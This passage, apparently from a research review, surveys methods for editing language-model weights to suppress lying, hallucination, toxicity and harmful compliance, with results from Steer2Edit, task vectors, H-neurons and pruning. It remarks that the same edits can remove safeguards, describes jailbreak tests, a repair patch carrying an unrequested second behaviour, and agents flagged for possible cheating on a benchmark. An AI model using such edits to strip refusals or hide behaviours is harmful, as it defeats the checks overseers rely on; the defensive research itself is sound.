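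Projecting r out of one matrix is rarely enough, because other modules can write r back into the residual stream. The editor has to project it out of every matrix that writes to the stream. This usually changes almost every number in each matrix but affects only one direction of its output, so the number of altered weights is a poor measure of how drastic an edit is.

The same algebra can remove a safeguard as readily as a fault, because nothing in it depends on what r stands for.

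### A separate strength for each component

Projecting r out of every component treats one that writes heavily along r the same as one that barely writes along it. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each component its own edit strength, where a component is either the output weights of one attention head or the output column of one feed-forward neuron.

The researchers start from a steering vector v that points towards the behaviour they want. For truthfulness, they had the model answer questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and used a second model to sort the answers into truthful and hallucinated. They computed v by subtracting the average activations on the hallucinated answers from those on the truthful ones. For refusing harmful requests, they compared refusals of harmful prompts with helpful answers to ordinary prompts. Because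 the prompts in that comparison differ as well as the answers, v may partly track harmful subject matter.

Each component then receives the edit

W′ = W + λ v̂ k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is v scaled to length one, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length one. The vector k̂ is the input pattern that makes this component write along v, so the edit acts most strongly on inputs where the component was already doing so. Multiplying the formula out shows that the edit scales whatever the component writes along v by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest of its output alone. Choosing λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖ makes that factor zero, which is the projection described above. A positive λ strengthens the component's writing along v, and a negative one weakens or reverses it.

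To set λ, Sun and colleagues compute g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output. It runs from −1, for a component that works against the wanted behaviour, to 1, for one that works towards it. The strength is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a)),

where ρ limits the overall size of the edit and a controls how many components it skips. With ρ = 0.12 and a = 0.5, a component with g = 0.03 falls below the threshold of 0.06 and stays as it is. One with g = 0.09 gets λ = 0.5, and one with g = −0.12 gets λ = −1. For truthfulness and refusal, the best settings changed mainly a small number of attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B most of the truthfulness edits were negative, so the gain came largely from weakening heads that favoured false answers.

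The next table gives the results before and after editing. Useful ability is the average score on questions about school mathematics, code and common sense. Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses under two kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Target | Target score | Useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Truthfulness | 40.3 → 53.1 | 65.8 → 62.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
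| Llama-2-70B | Refusal | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Refusal | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |

Making a model safer lowered its ability score by about half a point in one case and 16 points in another. On the 70-billion-weight model, the score on school mathematics fell from 48.3 to 26.9. One reason for the large losses is that Sun and colleagues discarded settings that produced broken text on 20 simple prompts, then ranked the rest by the target score. With a milder setting, the model would presumably have kept more ability and refused less.

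The reported gains of 17.2 per cent in safety and 9.8 per cent in truthfulness are over activation steering at a matched level of useful ability, not over the unedited model. On the whole, editing does better than steering. The edit to Llama-2-7B raised the rate at which the model wrongly refused harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 60.1 to 66.4 per cent. Steering that produced a similar rate of wrongful refusals (65.8 per cent) reached only 60.5 per cent refusal under attack, compared with 88.1 per cent for the edit. The choice is less obvious on the 70-billion-weight model, where moderate steering brought refusal to 78.9 per cent and kept useful ability at 48.1.

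Sun and colleagues consider it essential to leave most components unedited, and tested this by spreading the edit over all of them. On Llama-3-8B, useful ability fell to zero on every benchmark, but the truthfulness score rose to 58.0, higher than with the successful sparse edit. The truthfulness test only measures whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than a false one, so a model can pass it without being able to answer anything. On Gemma-2-2B, the spread-out edit did slightly better than the sparse one on both measures, so whether sparsity helps depends on the model.

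### Editing a behaviour like a fact

Researchers developed knowledge editing to change individual facts, such as which city a model places the Eiffel Tower in. The best-known method, ROME, treats a feed-forward matrix as a memory in which an input pattern k (the key) retrieves an output Wk (the value). To make k retrieve a new value v*, it adds a rank-one correction:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, with uᵀk = 1.

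The condition on u guarantees that W′k = v*. Many vectors satisfy it, and the choice among them determines the side effects, because the output for any other input x changes by (uᵀx)(v* − Wk).

Suppose the editor wants the toy layer to output (4, 1) instead of (4, 13) when given the order to lie, k = (1, 2, 4). With u = (0, 0, 0.25), the correction changes the weight of 3 to zero and leaves the output for the plain question unchanged. With u = k/21, which also satisfies the condition u · k = 1, the second output for the plain question moves from 1 to about −1.9. ROME uses statistics about the model's usual inputs to choose a u that has little effect on their outputs.

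Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply such methods to ethical behaviour in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They write a moral situation as a question, such as how to behave when discussing who did what in a group project, and use the desired conduct as the new "fact". Their benchmark contains 1,001 scenarios. In nine open models, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning reliably changed the answer to the edited scenario, towards either good or bad conduct. Putting the desired behaviour in the prompt worked less consistently.

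The reported side effects on general ability are tiny. These are the averages over five edits of Llama-3-8B with ROME, each towards good conduct:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2 | 84.5 |

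The GSM8K figures are hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that the same model scored 68.5 per cent after a truthfulness edit. A test on which a model scores 99.6 per cent may also be too easy to reveal mild damage.

More important, a single edit changed the model's moral accuracy on scenarios outside the edited set. Huang and colleagues present this as a strength, since one edit can shift a model's conduct widely. But their own definition of the task requires the model to behave as before on every input outside that set. The edits failed that requirement, and the four benchmarks in the table could not detect the failure. For someone who wants to correct one misbehaviour, a change in unrelated moral judgements is a side effect, even if it is welcome.

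Changing a behaviour in one scenario is also a much smaller job than suppressing it wherever it occurs. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that confines its changes to directions that ordinary inputs barely use, and applied it to one layer of Llama-2-7B to make the model refuse harmful requests. Refusal under attack rose only from 49.9 to 50.3 per cent. They say the edit failed because refusal depends on many layers and because the constraint was too tight. The constraint protected useful ability, which fell by only half a point, but mostly because the edit had so little effect.

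### Subtracting a task vector

Another approach skips the search for weights altogether. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. To make a model less toxic, they first make a copy more toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic text. The task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and the edited model is

θ′ = θ − λτ,

where θ stands for all the original weights and λ sets the strength. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its entry in τ is 0.06, and subtraction with λ = 1 takes the weight to 0.44.

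The method relies on the assumption that if moving the weights one way strengthens a behaviour, moving them the opposite way weakens it. This is reasonable for small steps but not guaranteed for large ones. The method also subtracts everything the copy learned from the toxic text. If that text was abusive forum posts, this includes what the copy learned about forum posts in general.

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, try to remove those extras first. They compare the toxic task vector with task vectors from seven other fine-tuned copies of the same model, trained on material such as physics texts and instruction data. Whatever the toxic vector shares with the others presumably has nothing to do with toxicity, so they remove it and subtract only the remainder from the model's weights.

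At each layer, a task vector is a matrix, and its columns span the output directions that fine-tuning altered. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same directions, then P = UUᵀ projects onto them. The product P₁P₂ of two such projections leaves a direction intact if both task vectors altered it, and shrinks it otherwise. The amount of shrinkage is the squared cosine of an angle between the two sets of directions. Damirchi and colleagues treat a direction as shared if this number exceeds 0.85, which for two task vectors means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. With P_shared as the projection onto the shared directions, the part they subtract is

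τ_unique = τ − P_shared τ.

This can separate the two parts only if each task vector leaves some output directions unchanged, because if both changed every direction, everything would count as shared.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with two toxicity benchmarks, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, building a separate toxic vector from each. The control score is the average of four tests, which cover mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering.

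| Version of the model | ToxiGen (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The refined edit has two control scores, one for each toxic vector. It removed far more toxicity than plain subtraction and did less damage, which suggests that much of what plain subtraction removes is unrelated to toxicity. Damirchi and colleagues report a "47%" reduction for ToxiGen, which is a drop of 47 points, from 79.1 to 32.1, or 59 per cent of the original score.

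Model Surgery, an earlier method, trains a simple classifier to detect toxicity in the activations and uses it to choose which rows of the weights to shift. It did slightly better than the refined subtraction on RealToxicityPrompts and the control tests, but worse on ToxiGen. The refined subtraction's main practical advantage is that it needs only weights, so anyone can apply it to published fine-tuned models. It still needs a toxic copy, though. Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the same two datasets they used for testing, so the edit may work less well on other kinds of toxic text.

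The abilities that the edit preserves depend on the pool of other task vectors. When Damirchi and colleagues increased the edit's strength, control accuracy fell more slowly with a larger pool. Abilities that the pool doesn't cover are unprotected, as with Orgad and colleagues' set of ordinary answers.

### Edits written by a language model

All these methods apply a fixed formula. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), instead had a language model do the whole job. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. The smaller model tends to repeat itself endlessly while reasoning, a fault noted in its documentation. Astra identified a problem in the weights that caused these loops and edited 131,072 weights, 0.016 per cent of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems,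 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval tripled.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, ran the released weights again and confirmed the improvement, measuring a rise from 7.7 to 51.5 per cent. The edit changes the output columns of 64 neurons in each of two layers.

Researchers disagree about what the improvement means. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original post's experiments on small game-playing networks, though not the Qwen edit, and collected other researchers' objections. The main objection is that the edit stops the model from looping but doesn't make it better at mathematics. The gain also shrinks sharply under different sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. *Edits Without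 Abilities* (2026) cites an analysis describing the starting point as a pathological baseline.

Mendoza-Smith's measurements fit this reading. On a set of school mathematics problems, the unedited model reached the length limit 87 per cent of the time, so it could not finish and give a correct answer. Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, found much the same on another task. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the same small model, and over 600 paired runs the number of strictly correct answers rose from 44 to 77. Under a looser standard that ignores formatting, only the edited model was right in 64 pairs. In 36 of these, the original model had computed the correct value but failed to submit a correct answer. The edit corrected the calculation itself in only 13 of the 64.

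Other work suggests that the loops don't depend on one special set of weights. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* describes three edits to the same model for mathematics, all to a layer that the original edit didn't change. One changes 1,023 weights in a single column, and the other two change about 1 million and 2 million. *Edits Without Abilities* reports that one follow-up used a linear-program solver, a standard optimisation tool, to find a comparable edit that changes far fewer weights. It also reports that another follow-up showed the original edit to be a form of activation steering. The single-column edit shows how a weight edit can act as steering. It subtracts a vector u from one neuron's output weights, so the output changes by −au, where a is the neuron's activation. If a is roughly the same at every token, the edit has the same effect as adding a fixed steering vector. *A Bias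 in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found with gradients also stop the loops, in experiments that cost about $49 of computing time.

It is also unclear how much the editing model understands. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that an editor may find an edit that raises a score by searching, without understanding the network. The set-ups made such searching possible. Astra could run code and had a budget of forward passes through Qwen. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude as the editor, used a tool that ran the original and edited models side by side and reported the accuracy of each. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs, but notes that some of their other experiments rest on three or four correct answers.

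The Qwen repair is only partly encouraging for suppressing misbehaviour. Endless repetition is a fault nobody wants in any context, and removing it uncovered an ability the model already had. Lying is harder to suppress because the same ability is useful to a novelist. An editor would also have to recognise the misbehaviour. Ahmed notes that in the original experiments Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user), although it could after inspecting their attention patterns. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of add-ons for Qwen3.5-0.8B, one harmless and one that made the model lie constantly or run a scam. From the raw weights, Astra picked the malicious add-on in 23 of 32 trials, but it never identified what the add-on did.

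*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measures this kind of editing more systematically. It has 42 tasks, 13 of which ask an AI agent to repair a faulty network. The repairs include reducing sycophancy and projecting out directions that cause repetitive text. The rules forbid gradient descent and limit how often an agent can run the network. The score multiplies the improvement by e^(−2.23D), where D is the drop on benchmarks of other abilities, so a drop of 10 points (D = 0.1) cuts the score by a fifth. There are also smaller penalties for large edits and heavy use of compute.

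Average scores on the repair tasks ranged from 0.19 for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.57 for GPT-6.1-sol, which attempted only nine of the 13. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the agents largely failed to make targeted fixes without damaging general abilities. But they don't report the damage separately, so a score of 0.4 could come from a modest repair that harmed nothing or a better repair that harmed general abilities. The scores are lower bounds, because any run that the automatic audit flagged for possible cheating counts as zero until a person reviews it. Four of the repair tasks involve reasoning loops, the fault that Astra fixed. Of the four models that attempted them, only Opus 5.5 (on three tasks) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (on one) scored above zero.

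Testing for damage doesn't reveal everything an edit does either, since Mendoza-Smith showed that a sparse, useful patch can also introduce a behaviour nobody asked for.

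## Do the weights that are found cause the behaviour?

If deleting some weights makes a model lie less, those weights affect lying. This result alone doesn't show that the weights store the behaviour, or that the model can't lie without them. Five claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

| Claim about a set of weights or neurons | Test |
|---|---|
| They predict the behaviour | Use their activity to guess when the model will misbehave on new examples, and compare with random neurons |
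| Changing them changes the behaviour | Delete or rescale them, and compare with the same change to random ones |
| They are necessary | Remove them and check that the behaviour stops, whatever the prompt |
| They are sufficient | Switch them on where the behaviour is absent, or remove everything else, and see whether it appears |
| They are the only such set | Search for a different set that passes the same tests |

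Suppose a model lies whenever a certain total exceeds 10. When someone orders it to lie, neurons A, B and C each add 6 to the total, while neuron D becomes active but adds nothing. D predicts lying as well as the others do, but deleting it has no effect. Deleting A lowers the total from 18 to 12, so the model still lies. Deleting both A and B lowers it to 6 and stops the lying, so lying requires at least one of them. A and B are also sufficient on their own, because together they add 12. But A and C would pass the same tests, so A and B aren't the only such pair.

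An edit can suppress a behaviour even if the edited weights are not sufficient to produce it. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that were not sufficient for harmful answers, and the deletion still suppressed those answers. It matters more whether the weights are necessary, because if a separate set of weights can produce the behaviour alone, the behaviour may return on a prompt that nobody tested.

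### The hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a confident statement of something false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity reveals that an answer is a hallucination. They put each general-knowledge question to a model ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o marked the tokens that carried the answer itself, such as a name. For every neuron they then calculated

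contribution = size of what the neuron writes ÷ size of what its whole feed-forward block writes,

averaged over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply.

A probe trained on these numbers multiplies each neuron's contribution by a learned coefficient θ, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of hallucination. It was trained to give a high probability only for the answer tokens of wrong answers. Right answers and filler words served as counterexamples, to exclude neurons that are active for any answer or for grammar. An L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of all |θ|, pushed most coefficients to exactly zero. The neurons with positive coefficients are called hallucination neurons, or H-neurons.

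The neurons found made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total in all six models. The table gives the probe's accuracy, with the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons in brackets.

| Model | Share of neurons | General knowledge | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 86.6 (57.4) |
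| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons clearly predict hallucination, except on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons did better. The random neurons also did better than chance in almost every case, so some of the signal is spread widely through the network.

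To test for an effect on behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model ran. Four kinds of behaviour tended to increase with the factor: accepting a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopting false information from the prompt, abandoning a right answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions under a jailbreak. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result.

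The relationship was uneven. Some models became less compliant at intermediate factors, and sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful. If their interpretation is right, this makes sense, because a neuron that promotes compliance in general presumably also promotes compliance with reasonable requests.

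They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered general-knowledge questions with the neurons suppressed. This helps find an edit that does little harm, but those questions are no longer an independent test of harm.

### What the replication changed

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. The probe again predicted hallucinations. They report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. For Gemma it was 0.81 on general knowledge, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. They call their results stronger than the original ones, but they compared AUROC with chance, whereas Gao and colleagues compared accuracy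 with that of a probe on random neurons.

The choice of neurons was much less stable. The probe selected 22 neurons across the three sets of questions (10, 8 and 4), and 19 of them correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on random resamples of the training data and compared the selections by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69. A value of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons.

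The L1 penalty explains much of this instability. Suppose two neurons make identical contributions on every answer, and the best prediction needs their coefficients to add up to 2. The choices (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict equally well, and the penalty is the same for each because |θ₁| + |θ₂| is always 2. If the second neuron's contribution is always 1 per cent larger, a coefficient of 1.98 on that neuron alone gives the same prediction with the smallest penalty, so the first neuron drops out. In another sample of questions, the first neuron's contribution might be slightly larger, and the second would drop out instead.

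An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the coefficients, spreads weight across neurons, because coefficients of (2, 0) give a penalty of 4 and (1, 1) give only 2. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe with an L2 penalty and selected the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons were selected again. An L1 probe's list is therefore closer to a sample of one or two neurons from each of several correlated groups. Correlated neurons may write different things to the residual stream, so a neuron can't necessarily replace its partner. Cavus and colleagues propose intervening on the partners as a future test.

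None of the neurons selected for biomedical questions were also selected for web questions. Yet the probe trained on web questions scored 0.81 on the biomedical ones. Evidently, quite different neurons can be used to detect hallucination.

The intervention results are harder to interpret. Setting the H-neurons ("hallucination neurons") to zero in Gemma lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 0.496 to 0.472. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, a drop more than half as large. Doubling the H-neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490.

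Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline. However, their significance test compares suppression to no intervention, not to suppression of random neurons. They also marked refusals as wrong, so a model that replaced wrong guesses with "I don't know" would not score higher. And they tested accuracy, not the acceptance of false premises or the other behaviours that Gao and colleagues had measured, so their replication does not test the over-compliance interpretation. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to edit a model to give fewer false answers.

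### Does knowing the location help an editor?

The doubt goes back to work on facts. The layer that ROME edits was chosen with the help of causal tracing, a method for locating a fact in a model. It adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so the model no longer gives the right completion. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. The layers that restore the most seem to carry the fact.

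*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

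ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to suppression, and tracing never explained more than about 3 per cent of additional variation. They tentatively suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also warn that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best available.

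Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the answer depends on how one locates the weights. Causal tracing measures a component's effect on the output. They argue that it tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing those leaves the fact available to other components. They looked instead for the layers that look up the fact. For athletes, for example, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the feed-forward blocks where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. Then they fine-tuned only those blocks to make the model give a different sport.

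In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, these edits carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than the other edits, by more than 40 percentage points on one task. When the researchers retrained the edited models on half the original facts, the models recovered about 20 per cent of the other half, compared with up to 63 per cent after edits guided by causal tracing. The advantage was small when the task was to change every athlete in a sport, and only one of the tasks allowed a useful retraining test. Guo and colleagues agree with part of the earlier criticism, since edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than training the whole model.

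Later experiments planted facts in known places, so that a poor result couldn't be due to a failed search. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models facts about invented authors while changing only a random 10 per cent of the neurons' output weights. They then tried to remove the facts by training either those weights or a different random 10 per cent. Across four training methods, each repeated five times, training the original weights gave no significantly better balance between forgetting the facts and retaining everything else than training the other weights.

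Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the value of knowing the location. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Existing removal methods barely targeted the right weights. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation to the true location and 1 means a perfect match, the best scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. A method given the true location scored 0.915 and removed the details about as well as the best rival. After retraining on other people's details, the model it had edited also leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, the best rival prevented leaks after retraining equally well.

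The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but not whether the facts came back, which is where Boglioni and colleagues saw much of the benefit. Guo and colleagues also found a benefit after retraining. Location may therefore matter more for lasting suppression than for immediate suppression. But while Lee and colleagues changed only the location, the method given the location in *LACUNA* also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, so location may not explain all of the benefit there.

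Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts either in a model's original weights or in a small LoRA add-on. Their method for detecting where a fact was stored had an AUROC of 0.98. But the place where a fact was stored was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts, because editing through an add-on worked better for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. This shows that the form of an edit can matter more than the location of the fact, but it gives little guidance on how to choose among weights of the same kind.

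Another of their experiments does address that choice, by comparing their method for selecting which neurons' output weights to train with ten others, including random selection. Random selection did better than seven of the other nine under both training objectives. Lee and colleagues had likewise found that random selection generally beat three published localisation methods.

How useful tracing is for choosing which layers to edit also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that write by filling in masked words. In one, the layers that tracing picked out were almost exactly the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In the other, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much broader range of layers. Tracing can even place the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*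 (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 12, 16 or 20 for three phrasings.

All these experiments concern facts, but a misbehaviour may be more like a skill. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that further training changes which components produce a skill much more than which components hold knowledge, so components identified before training can be the wrong ones afterwards. This isn't a problem for a one-off deletion unless someone trains the model again.

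### Choosing by estimated effect

A sensible response is to choose weights or directions by the effect of changing them, rather than by where something is stored or active. Qian and colleagues do this for groups of weights. They estimate how much updating each group would help the model forget, subtract the predicted damage to other behaviour, and penalise groups with broad effects.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a similar change at OpenAI. They use a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a set of typically 2 million. OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after a bad fine-tuning, picked the latents whose activity had changed most, and tested each by steering. But fine-tuning can greatly change a latent's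 activity without that latent causing the misbehaviour.

The newer method needs only the misbehaving model. For one prompt, the researchers collect a bad reply and an acceptable one. For each reply they estimate how much its loss would rise if a latent went back to its average level:

attribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activations on the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the reply's loss with respect to a. The formula uses the same linear approximation that Orgad and colleagues apply to weights. The attribution difference is the score for the bad reply minus the score for the acceptable one.

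Suppose a latent is 0.4 above its average on the prompt, and g · d is −0.5 for the bad reply and −0.1 for the acceptable one. Its attributions are 0.20 and 0.04, so the difference is 0.16. If another latent is 3 above its average but g · d is zero for both replies, its difference is zero. That latent could rank first by activity, but it would not rank near the top by difference in attribution.

The method was tested with 35 pairs of replies on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs. In both cases, the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer a model towards or away from the misbehaviour than the 100 with the largest activation differences. The steering test matters because it doesn't rely on the approximation. The same latent came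 top in both cases. It is associated with provocative, over-the-top writing, and adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent.

Adding a latent at high strength shows that it can produce the behaviour, but the misaligned model may not depend on that latent to misbehave. Anyone editing the weights would still have to turn the latent's direction into a weight edit and check what else that edit removes.

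### Controls for a claim about location

The usual control is to make the same change to random weights or neurons, as Orgad and colleagues did with weights. This rules out the possibility that any damage of that size would have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much this control can miss. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed something the model always relies on, not information about a particular city.

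A claim that particular neurons cause misbehaviour should therefore also pass a swap test. If zeroing the neurons reduces lying, but replacing their activations with those from truthful prompts doesn't, they probably serve a general function that lying depends on.

Someone who claims to have found *the* neurons behind a behaviour should also check whether other neurons can produce it. Yavuz did this with two-step questions in three small models. One question was about the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made all three models prefer "Simba", and the equivalent change made them prefer the intermediate step on most of the other questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Between one and eight neurons were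 enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be more alternatives outside them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, where several incompatible ones passed the standard tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that changing just the prompt template can lead researchers to different components for the same task.

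Resampling is an easier check. As rules of thumb, Cavus and colleagues suggest treating a location as doubtful if repeated selections overlap by less than 0.7 on their measure, or if more than about 30 per cent of the chosen neurons correlate closely with a neuron outside the set. The weights that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues linked to lying would probably fall below the overlap threshold, because the selection varied so much with the set of prompts.

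Researchers also need to test the intervention on prompts they did not use to select the weights, and on abilities unrelated to the behaviour. Cavus and colleagues did not measure general ability, so the fall in accuracy after they suppressed H-neurons could be due to general damage to the model. They call measuring general ability the most important follow-up for anyone who wants to intervene on these neurons.

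## What does suppression cost in useful ability?

The measured loss of useful ability varies widely. In some experiments, models lost most of their ability to give harmful answers but only four or five points on general tests. In others, mathematical skill fell along with harmfulness. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what researchers remove, how they choose it and which models they use.

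### Deleting one weight in 100,000

Orgad and colleagues pruned three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, by zeroing between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of their weights. An automatic judge then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer must both comply and give specific, usable information to score high. The table gives scores before and after pruning for two of the models, with their safeguards bypassed for the harmfulness test.

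| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average on six reasoning and reading tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

The largest loss of ability in the table is five points, on Llama's reasoning and reading tests. Those tests are a fairer measure than trivia, because the researchers had used trivia accuracy to choose the strength of the edit. The researchers also tested mathematics, code and instruction following, and describe general ability as largely intact.

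The edit often makes the model's answer to a harmful request incoherent instead of replacing it with a better one. Under the strongest attack, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B sometimes repeated a single letter. The damage is fairly specific to harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coherence of its replies to them fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the coherence of its trivia answers fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

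The suppression is less complete than it appears in the table. The table's harmful requests come from AdvBench, which also supplied the examples for choosing the weights. Orgad and colleagues also tested the models on 150 requests from a different collection, this time with refusal disabled as well. The unpruned Llama scored 0.67 for harmfulness and the pruned one 0.35, so about half remained. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). A stronger edit might remove the rest, but it would presumably reduce useful ability by more than five points.

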